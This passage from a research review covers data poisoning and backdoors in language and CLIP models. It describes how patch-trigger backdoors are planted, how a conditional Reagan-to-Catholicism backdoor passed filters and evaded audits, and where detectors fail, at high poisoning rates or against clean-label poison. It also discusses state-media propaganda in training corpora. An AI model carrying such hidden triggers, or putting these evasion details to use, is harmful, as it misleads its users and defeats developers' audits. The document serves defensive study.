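Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on models biased towards Reagan. The simplest was to ask each model directly about its loyalties and favourite things and have GPT-5 judge whether something was off. GPT-5 reported a problem in every audit of the poisoned models and in 30% of audits of an unpoisoned Gemma-3. It was much worse at identifying the problem, and mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of its explanations for any model. The study had no unpoisoned control for the other three models.

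Having the model complete a sentence about its loyalty gave mixed results. GPT-5 flagged the poisoned Gemma-3 in 60% of these audits and the poisoned OLMo-2 in 100%, but it also flagged the control in 40%. Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model questions another at length, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the control. With the default prompts, the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 on its ten-point scale of how much a model needs attention, and the control scored 6.4.

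The audits did worse on the conditional version of the attack, which makes the model favour Catholicism when a question mentions Reagan. Direct questions raised an alarm in 80% of audits for Gemma-3 but in 20% or fewer for the other three models, compared with 10% for the control. GPT-5 never identified a backdoor from these questions. The conditional attack had already passed the informed data filter, so neither inspecting the samples nor questioning the model reliably exposed it.

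## What has been found in real scraped corpora

Nearly all the defences described so far were tested on poison that researchers had planted. A partial exception is the detector in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, which Huang, Erfani and colleagues also ran on an unmodified web scrape.

### A detector for captioned images

Huang and colleagues worked with CLIP, which learns from captioned images. One network turns each image into a list of numbers that gives its position in a space, and another places each caption in the same space. Training moves each image towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. To classify a new picture, a user compares its position with those of phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the nearest. An attacker can plant a backdoor by giving banana captions to pictures that contain a patch, so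 that the model places any picture with the patch near that phrase.

The data have no class labels, so a detector can't compare one class with another, as many image defences do. Huang and colleagues instead trained CLIP on the suspect data, poison included, and checked how isolated each image was within a random batch of 2,048 captioned images. One of their measures is the simplified local outlier factor:

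SLOF(q) = average of d(q) / d(o) over the k nearest neighbours o of q

Here d(x) is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. Suppose k is 2, an image has a d of 0.6, and its two nearest neighbours have d values of 0.2 and 0.3. The image's score is (0.6/0.2 + 0.6/0.3)/2, or 2.5. If its own d were 0.25, close to its neighbours' values, the score would be about 1. A second measure, DAO, raises each ratio to a power that depends on the local shape of the data, and gave similar results.

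Isolation works as a sign of poisoning because the batches are small, even though CLIP places images with the same trigger close together. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, most batches contain no poisoned images and few contain more than one, so a poisoned image's neighbours are nearly always clean. At 10%, a batch contains about 205 poisoned images, which become one another's neighbours. With k at 16, DAO's AUROC for a patch trigger then fell from 0.999 to 0.65. Raising k to 256 restored it, but a developer who doesn't know the poisoning rate would not know to do that.

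### Results on planted triggers

The main tests used CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, of which Huang and colleagues could still download 2.3 million. They poisoned 0.01% to 0.1% of these, or roughly 230 to 2,300 images, and tried two image networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with no defence, and SLOF's AUROC.

| Attack | ResNet-50: ASR (%) | ResNet-50: AUROC | Transformer: ASR (%) | Transformer: AUROC |
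|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 0.999 | 99.8 | 0.964 |
| Patch, clean-label | 95.0 | 0.971 | 19.0 | 0.715 |
| Photo filter | 78.7 | 0.996 | 41.4 | 0.977 |
| WaNet | 83.8 | 0.999 | 12.2 | 0.966 |
| Blended | 75.9 | 0.999 | 95.8 | 0.884 |
| Three triggers, three targets | 74.7 | 0.987 | 36.2 | 0.862 |
| One chosen image, no trigger | 100 | 1.000 | 100 | 0.985 |

The last attack has no trigger, but it repeats one picture with many different captions, so the poisoned samples still share an obvious pattern.

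The lowest score, 0.715, is for clean-label poison on the transformer, partly because the attack mostly failed there. The model had barely learned the trigger, so it was less likely to separate the poisoned images from the rest. But WaNet succeeded even less often and still scored 0.966, so the correct captions in clean-label poison probably matter too. A banana image with a patch on it still belongs near other banana images, whereas a deer image with a banana caption fits badly with the examples around it. On two other large collections, CC12M and RedCaps, the clean-label attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with ResNet-50, yet SLOF's AUROC was only about 0.9.

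A small drop in AUROC can mean many more false positives. With ResNet-50 on CC3M, SLOF could catch 95% of the ordinary patch samples while flagging 0.25% of the clean images, or about 5,700. To catch the same share of the clean-label samples, it had to flag 11% of the clean images, or about 258,000.

Huang and colleagues then removed the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and retrained a ResNet-50 model from scratch. The ASR fell below 1% for most attacks, but only to 9.6% for the photo filter and 15% for the three triggers with three targets. Accuracy on ImageNet, which was only 16% to 17% to begin with, changed by at most about one percentage point. Scoring the images took 15 minutes on four GPUs, not counting the initial training.

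They also tested an adaptive attacker who controlled the training, but the attack made the poison slightly easier to find. This result is weak evidence about an attacker who can only choose images and captions in advance to blend in with clean ones.

### The birthday-cake images in CC3M

Huang and colleagues next scored the original CC3M images, with no poison added, and inspected the top-ranked ones by hand. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions. Useless pairs like these help explain why discarding 10% of the data did so little harm.

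Others were near-identical pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", which appeared 798 times and made up about 0.03% of the data. The planted patch attack that had worked every time used less than a third as many images.

To check whether models had learned a natural backdoor from these pictures, the researchers adapted Neural Cleanse to search for a pattern that moved other images towards the cake caption. On their own model, trained on CC3M, the pattern they recovered controlled the output in 92.38% of tests on ImageNet pictures. On a public model from the open-source project OpenCLIP, a second recovered pattern did so in 98.92%. The number of cake images in the OpenCLIP model's training data is unclear, because OpenCLIP trained it on CC12M and the count of 798 is for CC3M.

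A search of this kind might find a pattern that controls the model even if no backdoor exists. As a control, Huang and colleagues ran it twice with a great white shark as the target, and the patterns worked only 45% and 13% of the time. But the shark searches started from random values, while the cake search had the considerable advantage of starting from one of the cake pictures. A fairer control would have started from an ordinary photograph of a shark. A model that sees a cake pasted onto another picture and answers "birthday cake" is also partly right, as with the tennis ball in ImageNet.

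The repeated pictures are in the data, and the two models respond strongly to patterns derived from them. Nobody is known to have planted them, and the caption reads like a label from a stock-image site. A detector developed on fixed triggers therefore found a real pattern in an unmodified scrape, which is the best evidence that such results can carry over. But the pattern was repeated and nearly fixed, like those used in the benchmarks, and a count of repeated captions would probably have found it too.

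The researchers looked only at the top of the ranking, so the search gives no estimate of what it missed.

### Later detectors for the same data

In August 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, introduced a detector called CASCADE that relies on the captions as well as the images. It first uses a captioning model to estimate what each image's caption should be like, and measures how far the real caption departs from that. It accepts the best-matching pairs as clean and takes the 100 worst-matching ones as a reference set of likely poison. Then it compares each remaining caption with the reference set and computes

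p = (1 + number of reference captions with α at least as high) / (1 + 100)

where α measures how much a caption differs from the others in the reference set. If only two reference captions are at least as unusual as the one under test, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. With a threshold of 0.05, CASCADE would accept that caption as clean.

CASCADE's second stage comes with a guarantee that it will wrongly accept at most 5% of the poisoned pairs it examines. The guarantee assumes that those pairs and the reference set are random draws from the same source. That is plausible when one attacker uses one set of caption templates, and the reference sets in the experiments were at least 92% poison. A web scrape could contain poison from several unrelated attackers, and the poison that is easiest to find might look nothing like the rest. If the scrape contained no poison, CASCADE would still choose 100 clean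 pairs as its reference set.

Chen and colleagues tested nine planted attacks on CC3M at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Detection AUROC averaged 0.987, and the lowest were 0.936 for BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its trigger for CLIP, and 0.945 for a clean-label attack. Catching every poisoned pair meant flagging 5.8% of clean pairs on average, which would be about 190,000 pairs in the full dataset. In the hardest adaptive test, the attacker optimised the trigger and replaced the caption templates with varied descriptions of the target. The AUROC fell to 0.939, and the attack still succeeded 11% of the time after filtering, down from 79%.

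The comparison with older detectors is less reliable. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.845 for DAO on Blended, far below the 0.999 that Huang and colleagues reported. It also reports that DAO catches every Blended sample while flagging only 3.3% of clean pairs. That would require an AUROC of at least 0.967, so at least one of the paper's figures for DAO must be wrong. For two other detectors, several of the paper's false positive rates match those of Huang and colleagues to the second decimal place, although the two studies used different poisoning rates and measured false positives at different true positive rates.

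*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes a method that compares the objects a poisoned CLIP model detects in an image with those outlined by a separate model, and treats mismatches as possible triggers. The researchers planted 1,500 poisoned samples to test it. Chen and colleagues also planted all their poison, and did not repeat the search of unmodified CC3M.

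### State media in training corpora

The cake pictures were probably an accident. The evidence for deliberate attempts to influence what people or models learn from the web varies in strength. Published content may not end up in a training corpus, and finding it in one does not show that it changed a model.

The most complete evidence concerns Chinese state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 from an app that promotes official ideology. They then searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the corpus and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned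 political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

To measure the effect on a model, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an older open model, on different sets of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Random Chinese web text and other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had weaker effects, so the scripted articles' influence seems to come from more than their language and subject. But the articles were concentrated in extra training for a model that had seen little Chinese, which is quite different from a 1.64% share of a large corpus.

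The evidence from commercial models is indirect. Waight and colleagues gave models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, and the models completed them correctly 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that they had trained on such text. The researchers also had people compare the models' answers about China in Chinese and English, and the Chinese answer was more favourable in 75% of comparisons. Ordinary Chinese writing could account for some of that difference. The researchers acknowledge that none of their six studies is decisive alone, and believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. They compare this influence to data poisoning, although it can occur without anyone intending to change models.

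This is the closest real case to diffuse poisoning, because the text looks like ordinary news and needs no trigger. The researchers found it only because they had the source articles, and their method would miss articles that had been thoroughly rewritten.

Other countries' state media are also in training data. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state-media articles in the FineWeb corpora by matching web addresses. State media made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. These figures include independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC.

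Within English state media, the share of text from outlets whose governments control their content rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The jump after 2024 happened mainly because independent outlets blocked web crawlers. The proportion of slanted text in a corpus can therefore rise without anyone publishing more of it. Li and colleagues measured an effect on models' answers about territorial disputes, but they gave the models articles to read while answering, so the result does not show what training on those articles would do.

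### Campaigns aimed at models

A pro-Russian network known as Portal Kombat or Pravda is a clearer case of apparent intent. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) summarise the investigations into it in *TildeOpen LLM*. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network of more than 190 websites in February 2024. Later investigators counted 3.6 million articles from that year and concluded that the network's apparent aim was to fill models' training data, not to reach human readers. In an audit of ten leading chatbots, about a third of the answers repeated the network's false claims. But some chatbots search the web as they answer, so a repeated claim need not have come from training. Neither the article count nor the audit shows how much of this material entered any training corpus.

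TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes an online movement of AI opponents who want to make models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. The tests by Zhang and colleagues showed that text from some anti-crawler tools could pass reproduced curation pipelines. Some of it therefore probably reaches training data, but the tests do not show that it has harmed a released model. Artists can also use image-cloaking tools, such as Nightshade, to slightly alter their pictures to try to mislead models trained on them. Download counts for such tools do not show how many altered pictures end up in a dataset or what effect they have.

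Of these studies, only the one by Bergmanis and colleagues applied a defence to real scraped text. While building TildeOpen, a language model for 34 European languages, they first excluded web domains on public and custom blocklists, including the Pravda network and outlets under EU sanctions. They still found propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 topics by vocabulary and dropped the topics whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, presumably including many accurate ones.

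The paper does not compare TildeOpen with a model trained on the unfiltered data, so the effect of the filtering is unknown. Waight and colleagues' results suggest that blocking domains alone would not be enough. Only 12% of the documents they matched came from known government or news domains, so a blocklist of those domains would have missed the other 88%.

### Estimating how much a detector missed

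A developer could estimate the missing true positive rate by planting test poison in the scraped data. Someone outside the detection team would secretly add varied test items and keep a sealed list of them. The team would run its detector and check the flagged items by hand as usual, then open the list to see how many test items it had caught. The team would then remove all the test items before training the real model.

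If the team catches s of S test items and also confirms F items of real poison, a simple estimate of the real total is

F × S / s

Suppose the list has 100 samples with fixed patterns, 50 with ordinary-content triggers and 50 of diffuse poison. The team catches 98, 20 and 2 of them respectively, which is 120 out of 200, or 60%. If the team also confirms 30 real items, the formula divides 30 by 0.6 and gives an estimated total of 50, which means the team missed 20. But the 60% depends on the mixture the tester chose. If all 30 real items have fixed patterns, a better estimate is about 31 items of that kind, with one missed, and the number of items of other kinds remains unknown.

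Results therefore need to be reported separately for each kind of poison, with enough samples of each. Catching 2 of 50 samples is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. When the detection rate is low, finding no poison in a real corpus is also weak evidence that there is none. If a defence detects each poisoned sample independently at a rate of 4%, it has a 13% chance of missing all 50 samples in a corpus that contains 50. Samples from one campaign are likely to be missed together, which would make that chance higher.

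Huang and colleagues tested planted triggers and searched the original CC3M data in separate experiments. The search would have been more informative if they had first mixed several kinds of test poison into the data, because they could then have measured how many of the poisoned samples reached the top of the ranking and how many of those a reviewer recognised. A reviewer who easily notices hundreds of identical cakes might still miss a correctly captioned picture of a cat in a hat.

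Diffuse poison is harder to seed because it may take hundreds or thousands of samples to have an effect, and one sample may contain no sign of poisoning that a reviewer could confirm. The tester would have to add whole sets of samples, after first showing on a separate model that each set works. Adding the sets after the download would not test earlier steps, such as text extraction and quality filtering. Publishing the sets on live websites would test those steps, but would put poison into other people's datasets.

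Even a well-designed set of test poison covers only the methods its designers thought of. A high catch rate on that set would not extend to an adaptive attacker or to kinds of poison the set leaves out. An estimate of the number of missed samples would not show whether they were enough to change the model either, because the amount needed varies so much between attacks.
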